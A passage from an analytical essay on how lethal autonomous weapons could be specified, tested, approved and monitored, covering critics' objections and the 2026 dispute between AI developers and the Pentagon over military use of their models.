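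For the running example, a legal reviewer would need the target list, the operating limits and the error rates for each kind of vehicle, because the legal conclusion may differ between a desert and a public road. An opinion that the weapon is lawful "when used as intended" is worth little if the intended use is vague. The legal review and the safety case should therefore rest on the same written limits and software version, although legal approval doesn't settle how many mistakes are acceptable.

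Under 882E, officials make that decision, and other Pentagon instructions set how senior they must be. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the weapon's users must also agree. When a weapon enters service, nobody has to represent the civilians who will live near it. Nagy and Sivapragasam list the people with an interest in such a system. They describe the programme manager as "Pressured to meet military requirement; accepts safety risk" and the possible victim, civilian or military, as unaware of the hazard.

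Independent assessors could reduce that pressure, but they need access to the evidence, which depends largely on the contract. If a contract cites 882E without naming particular tasks, only the definitions and general requirements bind the contractor. The government must receive rights to the data in the hazard records, including related tests and analyses, but those rights need not cover the training images or the trained model. Nagy writes in a 2022 paper on procurement that AI functions make it difficult to set requirements and then to specify the data a contractor must deliver. Before signing, while they can still choose another contractor, buyers should ask for the training data, the labels, every failed test and the right to let outsiders examine them.

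Heidy Khlaaf, who co-wrote the Adelard templates, later became chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. AI Now argues that outsiders cannot check how military AI is developed or used, because companies keep its development secret and its use is classified. It says that firms that profit from selling the systems end up setting the thresholds for acceptable performance. It cites Lavender and Gospel, Israeli systems for generating targets in Gaza. According to AI Now, only the AI providers know the details of how these systems were evaluated, which is a significant conflict of interest. It wants a moratorium on military uses of AI until there is enough evidence that they are safe.

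Lavender and Gospel recommend targets to people, so they aren't autonomous weapons. The Israeli military denied in 2024 that it used AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Armed forces usually defend secrecy by saying that adversaries would use published information to find weaknesses, which is the reason a Pentagon official gave for withdrawing public test reports. They can also point out that they run their own operational tests and don't rely only on the vendor's results.

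That may justify keeping some results from the public, but not from an assessor who has a security clearance and is paid by neither the vendor nor the office buying the weapon. Outsiders can't easily verify AI Now's claim that only the providers know the details, because the secrecy AI Now complains about also hides any checks the armed forces make. But its point about incentives holds whether or not that claim is true, because a vendor that chooses the test, the pass mark and what to disclose can make almost any product look acceptable.

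### Change after approval

An approval covers the version that officials examined. The standard requires the government to keep a record of that configuration for the life of the system, and someone must formally accept the risk again if a new hazard emerges or a known one proves worse than expected. This worked well enough when software rarely changed. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), a presentation on US Army aviation, describes a move to off-the-shelf systems and continuous software delivery without detailed safety guidance, while the Army is losing experienced staff.

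Bloomfield and colleagues want a separate argument for changes, in which engineers show that the change is right, that they have made it correctly, and that the organisation can keep track of such changes. Because nobody can trace how retraining altered each requirement, they recommend more tests afterwards and a limited release first. A new version of the weapon could fly missions without the ability to fire while engineers compare its decisions with those of the approved version.

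Refusing to update can also be dangerous. Suppose engineers discover that the approved classifier labels a new model of ambulance as a tank. They retrain it, but the new version has passed only a week of tests. Neither version has a sound safety case for use where these ambulances may be present. The commander can restrict the old version to zones the ambulances can't reach, or stop using the weapon until testers have finished with the new version. A specification should name both options in advance, because during a battle people will be tempted to install the update before testing is finished.

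A safety case covers a fixed version of the weapon, so if the weapon learns during a mission, engineers would have to argue that every version it might become is acceptably safe. Adelard suggests setting permitted ranges for parameters that change too often for the normal process. That could work for a setting such as camera brightness, but in a classifier with millions of parameters, small changes within the permitted ranges can combine to change how it classifies an ambulance. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) quotes an earlier study of autonomy that found conventional testing "inadequate for testing software that learns and adapts". Until there is a better method, an assessor could accept a safety case only if the weapon doesn't learn in flight.

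Once a weapon is in service, incident reports are the main way to find out that its safety case was wrong. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, a note from the law firm Wiley, describes a 2026 proposal that Pentagon staff and contractors report AI incidents, including when a system causes unintended harm or could foreseeably do so, operates outside its approved limits, or performs materially worse. Staff would also report weaknesses that haven't caused harm. The definition is usefully broad and seems to cover a strike that only the distance check prevented, but the word "unintended" might exclude civilian deaths that a commander had accepted.

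People can report only what they know about. If the weapon destroys a lorry that it took for a tank, its own record will show a successful attack on a tank. Someone has to check the record against images taken afterwards or by visiting the site. They should check a random sample of strikes as well as those that draw complaints, because a strike in an empty desert may draw none.

The results can then be used to test the original claim. If the weapon wrongly attacks one in 10,000 of the other vehicles it meets, 1,000 encounters should produce 0.1 wrongful attacks on average, and the chance of two or more is about 0.5%, assuming the encounters are independent. One confirmed wrongful attack could be bad luck, but the army should still stop using the weapon until someone has investigated. Two would mean that the claimed rate is almost certainly wrong where the army is using the weapon, and the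 approval should lapse without needing a decision from the programme manager.

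## Whether any specification could be adequate

Withdrawing approval after two wrongful attacks makes sense only if the specification was worth meeting in the first place. Some critics think that no specification for a lethal autonomous weapon could be adequate, but they don't all mean the same thing by "adequate". A specification could be:

- *complete*, if it covers every situation the weapon might encounter;
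- *verifiable*, if people can show before they use the weapon that it meets the specification;
- *sufficient*, if meeting the specification makes it acceptable to use the weapon.

A specification can be adequate in one sense but not in another. The rule "attack only military objectives" covers every situation, but no test could show that a weapon will always comply. Engineers can verify "never fire outside the zone", but that rule doesn't protect a bus inside the zone. A weapon could also meet every technical requirement and still be used in a war of aggression.

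Besides the legal argument about judging each strike in advance, critics have four main reasons for doubt.

### Too many situations to list

The roboticist Noel Sharkey and Human Rights Watch both argued in 2012 that war is too unpredictable for anyone to program a weapon to cope with it. Human Rights Watch gave the example of a mother who runs towards a soldier because her children are playing with toy guns near him. A soldier would probably understand what was happening, but a machine might register two armed people and a third one charging. Laid out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

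1. To specify safe behaviour, engineers have to anticipate the situations the weapon will encounter.
2. A battlefield can produce an unlimited number of situations, including some that nobody has seen before.
3. Engineers therefore can't anticipate them all.
4. A person in an unforeseen situation can fall back on common sense, but a machine can't.
5. Some of the machine's attacks will therefore be wrong in ways that its specification didn't rule out.

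The first premise of this argument against completeness is the weakest. If the weapon holds fire by default, engineers need to anticipate only the situations in which it fires. They can limit the number of those situations by confining the weapon to simple settings. Michael Schmitt, who defends the legality of some autonomous weapons, gave the examples of tanks in remote desert and warships far from shipping lanes.

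Critics can reply that holding fire by default doesn't help when a classifier confidently labels an unlisted ambulance as a tank. Simple settings can also change. Colijn and Podar point out that a system trained in one environment becomes less accurate as the environment changes during a war, and that an army may even change its uniforms.

The premise about common sense is weaker than it was in 2012. A general-purpose model that describes whole scenes might well notice that the guns are toys. The specification would then not have to cover every scene in advance. But because, as Colijn and Podar put it, "we cannot measure what we do not know to measure", testers would struggle to verify the model's judgement on scenes that nobody has thought of.

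An incomplete specification may not matter much in an empty desert, but it matters a great deal in a town, where it would omit many of the situations in which the weapon might fire.

### An enemy who chooses the conditions

Testers measure how often a weapon makes mistakes under conditions they choose. In war the enemy chooses some of the conditions, and a competent enemy will look for those in which the weapon does badly. The test results may then be of little use in predicting how the weapon will perform. This argument against verifiability would apply even if the engineers had listed every situation.

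Suppose a share $w_k$ of the vehicles on a road are of kind *k*, and the classifier wrongly flags a share $f_k$ of that kind as tanks. Its overall false-alarm rate is an average, so it can't be higher than the rate for the worst kind:

$$\sum_k w_k f_k \;\le\; \max_k f_k$$

Testers measure how often the classifier flags vehicles in one mix of traffic. An enemy who can change the mix can push that rate towards the rate for the type of vehicle flagged most often. If the classifier flags 10% of one model of lorry and nothing else, and that model made up 1% of the test traffic, the measured rate is 0.1%. On a road with only those lorries, the rate is 10%, a hundred times higher, although the classifier hasn't changed.

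Bad weather can also make a classifier fail, but the weather doesn't adapt when the classifier improves.

Enemies can try to deceive any weapon. Decoys fool pilots and jamming misleads guided missiles, yet armies still test both and learn something useful. A decoy that fools one pilot may not fool the next, though, and a pilot who spots the trick can warn the others by radio. Weapons with the same classifier will all tend to make the same mistake until somebody retrains and retests the classifier, and the enemy may well adapt faster than that.

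A better objection is that some requirements hold whatever the enemy puts in front of the camera. If ordinary code limits each weapon to four engagements, 50 weapons can make at most 200 wrongful attacks, however well the enemy understands the classifier. A specification can therefore limit the worst case as well as the average. This limit is easy to verify, but 200 wrongful attacks would still be a catastrophe. To make the worst case tolerable, the commander has to keep civilians out of the zone, and the enemy can interfere with that too, for example by forcing people to shelter beside its tanks. That would be a war crime, but it wouldn't release the attacker from its duties towards those people.

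The weight this argument deserves depends on the opponent. Test results may remain useful for months against an armed group with a few old tanks and no engineers, but a measured error rate could be out of date within days against a major army that has captured one of the weapons and taken it apart.

### Flash wars

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 directive, worries that when both sides have autonomous systems, the machines could start or escalate fighting by reacting to one another before people can intervene. He calls this a "flash war," after the "flash crash" on the American stock market.

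On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones share index, already down that day, fell about another 600 points in five minutes and regained most of them in the next 20. American regulators later described how a program had been selling many futures contracts at a pace that depended on trading volume, regardless of price. Fast-trading programs bought the contracts and passed them back and forth, which raised the volume and made the first program sell even faster. The slide in futures stopped after the exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds.

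Applied to weapons, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Two sides' autonomous systems may respond to each other faster than people can intervene.
2. Each side keeps its rules secret, so neither can test its own system against the other's.
3. The two systems together may do something that neither side wanted, even if each one meets its own specification.
4. An exchange can halt trading for everyone, but nobody has the power to halt a war.
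5. So it may be unacceptable to field a weapon even though it meets its specification.

This is mainly an argument against any specification being sufficient. As a toy example, suppose side A answers each attack with 20% more force than it received, and side B answers with 10% less. Each full exchange multiplies the force by 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08. If an exchange takes ten seconds, the fighting is about 100 times as intense after ten minutes, or 60 exchanges. If side B instead answers with 20% less, the multiplier is 0.96, and after 60 exchanges the force is less than a tenth of its original level. Side A's rule is the same in both cases, and its engineers can't tell which outcome they will get because it depends on how strongly side B's software is set to respond.

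Two booksellers on Amazon produced a harmless version of this in 2011. One always set its price slightly below the second's, and the second set its price about 27% above the first's, which drove the price of a biology book about flies to more than $23 million.

The analogy with markets is far from exact. Programs can trade thousands of times a second at almost no cost, whereas missiles have to be deployed first, take time to arrive, and are limited in number. There is no known case of a flash war, so the evidence that one could happen comes from this analogy and from how interacting software generally behaves. The analogy also understates the danger in one respect, because a strike cannot be undone the way the exchanges cancelled many of the most absurd trades.

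The risk is probably small for the tank-hunting weapon in its marked zone, because the war has already started and a weapon limited to four attacks can't take part in 60 exchanges. The risk is greater where two armies face each other in peacetime. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe an autonomous system on a border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire, or recommends doing so. They also think these weapons could destabilise relations before anyone uses them. Governments that can't tell how good a rival's systems are may overinvest to be safe and look for conflicts in which to test their own.

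Scharre raises a related concern, that identical weapons can fail together. Suppose each of 100 weapons has a 1% chance of a serious failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, about one weapon fails each day, and the army can deal with it. If a single fault in their shared software causes the failures, the average is the same, but there may be no failures for months and then 100 on one afternoon. To the other side, 100 simultaneous attacks would look like a deliberate offensive.

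This kind of shared failure has happened to piloted aircraft. In 2007, a software fault common to a group of American F-22 fighters disabled their navigation systems and some of their communications when they crossed the International Date Line. They had to follow their tanker aircraft back to Hawaii.

An army could guard against this by installing different classifiers in different weapons. Each classifier would need its own full set of trials, though, and the classifiers might still share some faults.

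The other remedy is agreement between states. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Scharre proposed an accord on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies promised, among other things, not to simulate attacks on each other's ships. States could agree on how to mark an autonomous vessel, how it should behave when another ship comes close, and which areas both sides will keep such vessels out of. Compliance would be hard to inspect, because an overnight software update can change how a vessel behaves. But the 1972 agreement didn't depend on inspections either, since both navies wanted to avoid an accidental war and each could see how the other's ships behaved.

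A state can adopt some of this without waiting for a treaty. A specification could forbid a weapon from returning fire in peacetime without a human decision, at least where no lives are in immediate danger. The state would lose an unmanned boat now and then, which seems an acceptable loss for avoiding a war.

### Whether a machine may kill at all

The philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow, who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, have an objection that better engineering can't answer. They question only whether meeting a specification is enough. Even if the specification is complete and engineers have verified every line of it, a person the weapon kills may still have been wronged.

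Asaro's version, from 2012, starts from the right not to be killed arbitrarily:

1. Killing a person is arbitrary unless somebody has considered whether there is good enough reason to do it in the circumstances.
2. Only someone who can understand what a human life is worth can consider that properly.
3. A machine has no such understanding.
4. When an autonomous weapon selects its own targets, no human considers the particular killing.
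5. The killing is therefore arbitrary, even if a human would have made the same choice.

The usual objection is that war has always involved killing people without considering them individually. An artillery crew firing at a trench doesn't consider the men in it one by one, and a pilot doesn't know most of the people a bomb kills. Horowitz, among others, has questioned whether death from an autonomous weapon is less dignified than death from a shell or a machine gun. If the artillery crew's general decision to fire at the trench is enough, a commander's decision about tanks in a marked zone may be enough too.

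Asaro's supporters can answer that the gunners at least chose that trench at that moment, while the commander has left a machine to determine who will die. This difference is one of degree. It is fairly small between a shell fired at a map reference and a weapon sent into a small piece of desert for twenty minutes, but much larger when the weapon roams a city for a week looking for armed men.

In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow accepted that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in certain restricted settings is stronger than critics had admitted. He still thought that such targeting fails to respect the humanity of the enemy, because even in war combatants owe each other some recognition as persons. He acknowledged that this argument is strongest when it treats the robot itself as the killer. If the robot is only a means that soldiers use to kill, whether using it is disrespectful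 depends on conventions, as it does with the treatment of the dead, and those conventions can change. Sparrow nevertheless concluded that the argument was strong enough to justify a ban.

This view is hardest to defend when the machine would save lives. If soldiers would wrongly kill ten civilians in a certain kind of operation and an autonomous weapon would kill five, anyone who insists on human decisions has to justify the five extra deaths to the victims' families. Asaro can reply that rights shouldn't be traded in this way, and many people accept a similar principle elsewhere. Most would refuse to let a computer sentence defendants without a judge, even if it made fewer mistakes. But the comparison is imperfect, because the occupants of a bus can't argue with a pilot the way a defendant can argue with a judge.

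No trial could settle the dignity argument, so a specification can address it only by limiting what the weapon attacks. The argument has full force against weapons that hunt people and almost none against a gun that shoots down unmanned missiles. The tank-hunter in the running example falls in between, because its target profile describes a tank but the tank has people inside. A state that accepts the argument only for weapons that target people could still use the tank-hunter, while one that accepts it for every death could not.

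### The case for allowing them

In his 2013 defence of autonomous weapons, a reply to Human Rights Watch, Schmitt mainly argues that critics confuse an unlawful weapon with an unlawful use of a weapon. The law bans a weapon outright only for a few reasons, such as being impossible to direct at a military objective or causing needless suffering. A weapon that can't tell civilians from soldiers may still be lawful where there are no civilians, just as an unguided bomb may be lawful in a desert and unlawful in a city. He adds that if an autonomous weapon would spare more civilians than the alternatives, the duty to take precautions may oblige a commander to use it.

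The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued that a ban wouldn't work and might do harm. Automation arrives gradually, so there may be no clear point at which a defensive aid becomes a banned weapon. Inspectors would struggle to enforce a ban, since the same drone could be legal with one version of its software and illegal with another. The states that complied would be those least likely to misuse the weapons. A ban would also give up any reduction in civilian deaths that the technology might bring.

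They also replied to Sparrow's earlier worry that nobody could fairly be blamed for what an autonomous weapon did. They thought it would be wrong to refuse a real reduction in harm just to ensure there was an individual to prosecute, and that the state that used the weapon would be responsible in any case. Instead of a ban, they wanted states to develop common standards step by step, beginning with their own legal reviews and openness about how they conduct them.

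Arkin's case depends on machines eventually making fewer unlawful attacks than soldiers do. He supported a moratorium until they reach that standard, and thought there could be a moral duty to use them if they did. He wanted them to work alongside soldiers in narrow missions, where they might also record and report abuses by soldiers or machines.

These are good arguments, and none of them requires a complete specification. Schmitt's argument requires only some settings in which the weapon is safe enough, and Arkin's requires only a fair comparison with people. But they depend on armies using the weapons only in settings where the evidence supports them. Human Rights Watch doubts that armies will do this, with some reason. An army that has paid for a weapon designed for the desert will be tempted to use it in a town when it is losing there, and crews have used other weapons in ways they weren't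 intended for.

Anderson and Waxman's alternative to a ban has had 13 years to develop, with mixed results. The United States and Britain have written national rules. But the Pentagon has taken its test reports off its public website, and the states negotiating at the UN removed even the word "reliability" from their text. Standards can hardly spread between states that don't show each other how they apply them.

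### What AI developers said in 2026

Most of these writers had purpose-built systems in mind. In 2026 the question became whether a general-purpose model could run a fully autonomous weapon. The companies that make such models had to take a position because the Pentagon wanted contracts that allowed any lawful use.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, refused to provide the company's AI for fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power such weapons, which need "proper guardrails, which don't exist today". He didn't object to the weapons in principle, and said that they "may prove critical for our national defense". He had offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable, but it had not accepted.

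This amounts to a claim that nobody can currently verify that such a system is safe enough. It has some weight because few companies advertise their products' limits, and because Anthropic has seen how its models fail. But Amodei published no error rates with the statement, so outsiders can't check it. The models have also improved since February. The part about guardrails may stay current longer, since it depends on testing and oversight as well as the model's capability.

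The Pentagon's response was partly personal. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had handled the negotiations, called Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex" (Fortune, 2026). The department's more serious argument was that decisions about the use of force belong to the government and that no supplier should have a veto. It has also said it doesn't intend to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the two sides disagreed mainly about who gets to set the limit.

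These are the main events, taken from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and a case summary, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Defense Secretary Hegseth orders that every AI contract allow "any lawful use" |
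| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept, or face designation as a supply chain risk |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans |
| 27 February | President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products |
| 3–4 March | The department formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk and notifies the company |
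| 27 August | A federal court in California rules that the measures were unlawful |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds a designation under a different law, by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the two rulings can both stand because they rest on different statutes. The California judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, but noted that the department was free to choose another supplier. The Washington court applied a 2018 law with a broader definition of supply chain risk. According to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for the department's decision and held that it had acted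 because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, as writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The designation upheld in Washington therefore remains in force and bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. The request for a rehearing was still undecided on 20 November. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably take the case.

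Anthropic's ban was only a contract term. The California court found that the company had no technical means of enforcing it and couldn't directly see how the department used the model. So even if the department had accepted the ban, Anthropic couldn't have verified that the department was complying.

The majority in Washington reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion. That fairly describes what a military buyer wants from a general-purpose model. But if a weapon received every new model, its safety case would keep going out of date.

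OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within days of Anthropic's refusal. OpenAI (2026) lists among its red lines "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". The contract wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* is narrower, forbidding use of the system to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". On a plain reading, this ban applies only where another rule already requires human control. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement, which isn't the same as human control of each strike, and it allows autonomous weapons that pass its reviews.

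OpenAI also says that it won't put its models on "edge devices", meaning computers in the field such as those on board drones, and that it can check for itself that nobody crosses its red lines. Keeping models off edge devices is a more useful safeguard than the contract wording, because a weapon that has lost its link couldn't reach the model. It would not by itself prevent a model in a data centre from choosing targets for a weapon that is still connected.

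Google's agreement followed in April. According to The Next Web, it allows "any lawful government purpose" and states that the system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". "Appropriate" would be as hard to test here as in the Pentagon's directive. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* describes a contract that also gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions and reportedly requires it to help adjust its safety settings when the government asks. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the wording on weapons "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" in a post quoted in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). The Pentagon's March deal with xAI used similar language, according to Built In's *Google Is Deepening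 Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google differ less in their public positions than in their contracts. All three say their models shouldn't run autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but none of the contracts includes a measurable condition for when that would change, such as a maximum error rate. This strengthens the government's side of the argument. If a supplier can't state what evidence would satisfy it, an official may reasonably ask why its judgement should count for more than the military's.

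### The Autonomous Warfare Command

While the courts were considering the Anthropic case, the Pentagon was planning to use far more unmanned weapons. On 30 September 2026, five days after the ruling in Washington, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*), at the same level as the headquarters that run American operations in the Middle East or the Pacific. Each armed service would also set up its own command to supply it (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

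The Pentagon's schedule for setting up its Autonomous Warfare Command is short. An internal memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), calls for the Pentagon to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and for the command to have an initial capability by 1 October 2027. Creating the command requires legislation, but if Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

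The name is a little misleading, because much of the plan concerns cheap unmanned equipment in large numbers, and many of those drones may have human pilots. The approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", adapt quickly, and make the enemy spend more than the United States does. It doesn't mention testing or civilian harm. The omission is not very significant, because mission statements are short and the directive still applies to the command's weapons.

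Buying one design in large numbers gets an army a good price, but it can also leave thousands of weapons with the same fault. Rapid adaptation is the right response to an enemy who changes the conditions, but each change needs new tests, and the Pentagon has cut the office that oversees them. A command that released new software every month but tested it once a year would be relying mostly on results for versions it no longer used.

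A single headquarters could also make these problems easier to manage. The services run scattered drone programmes, so when one finds a fault, the others may not hear of it. One command could record which software version each weapon runs, collect reports of all near misses, and withdraw a faulty version everywhere on the same day. It could also refuse to accept any weapon without a stated error rate, which no supplier's contract or international text has yet required. Congress could make this requirement a condition of the legislation the Pentagon needs.
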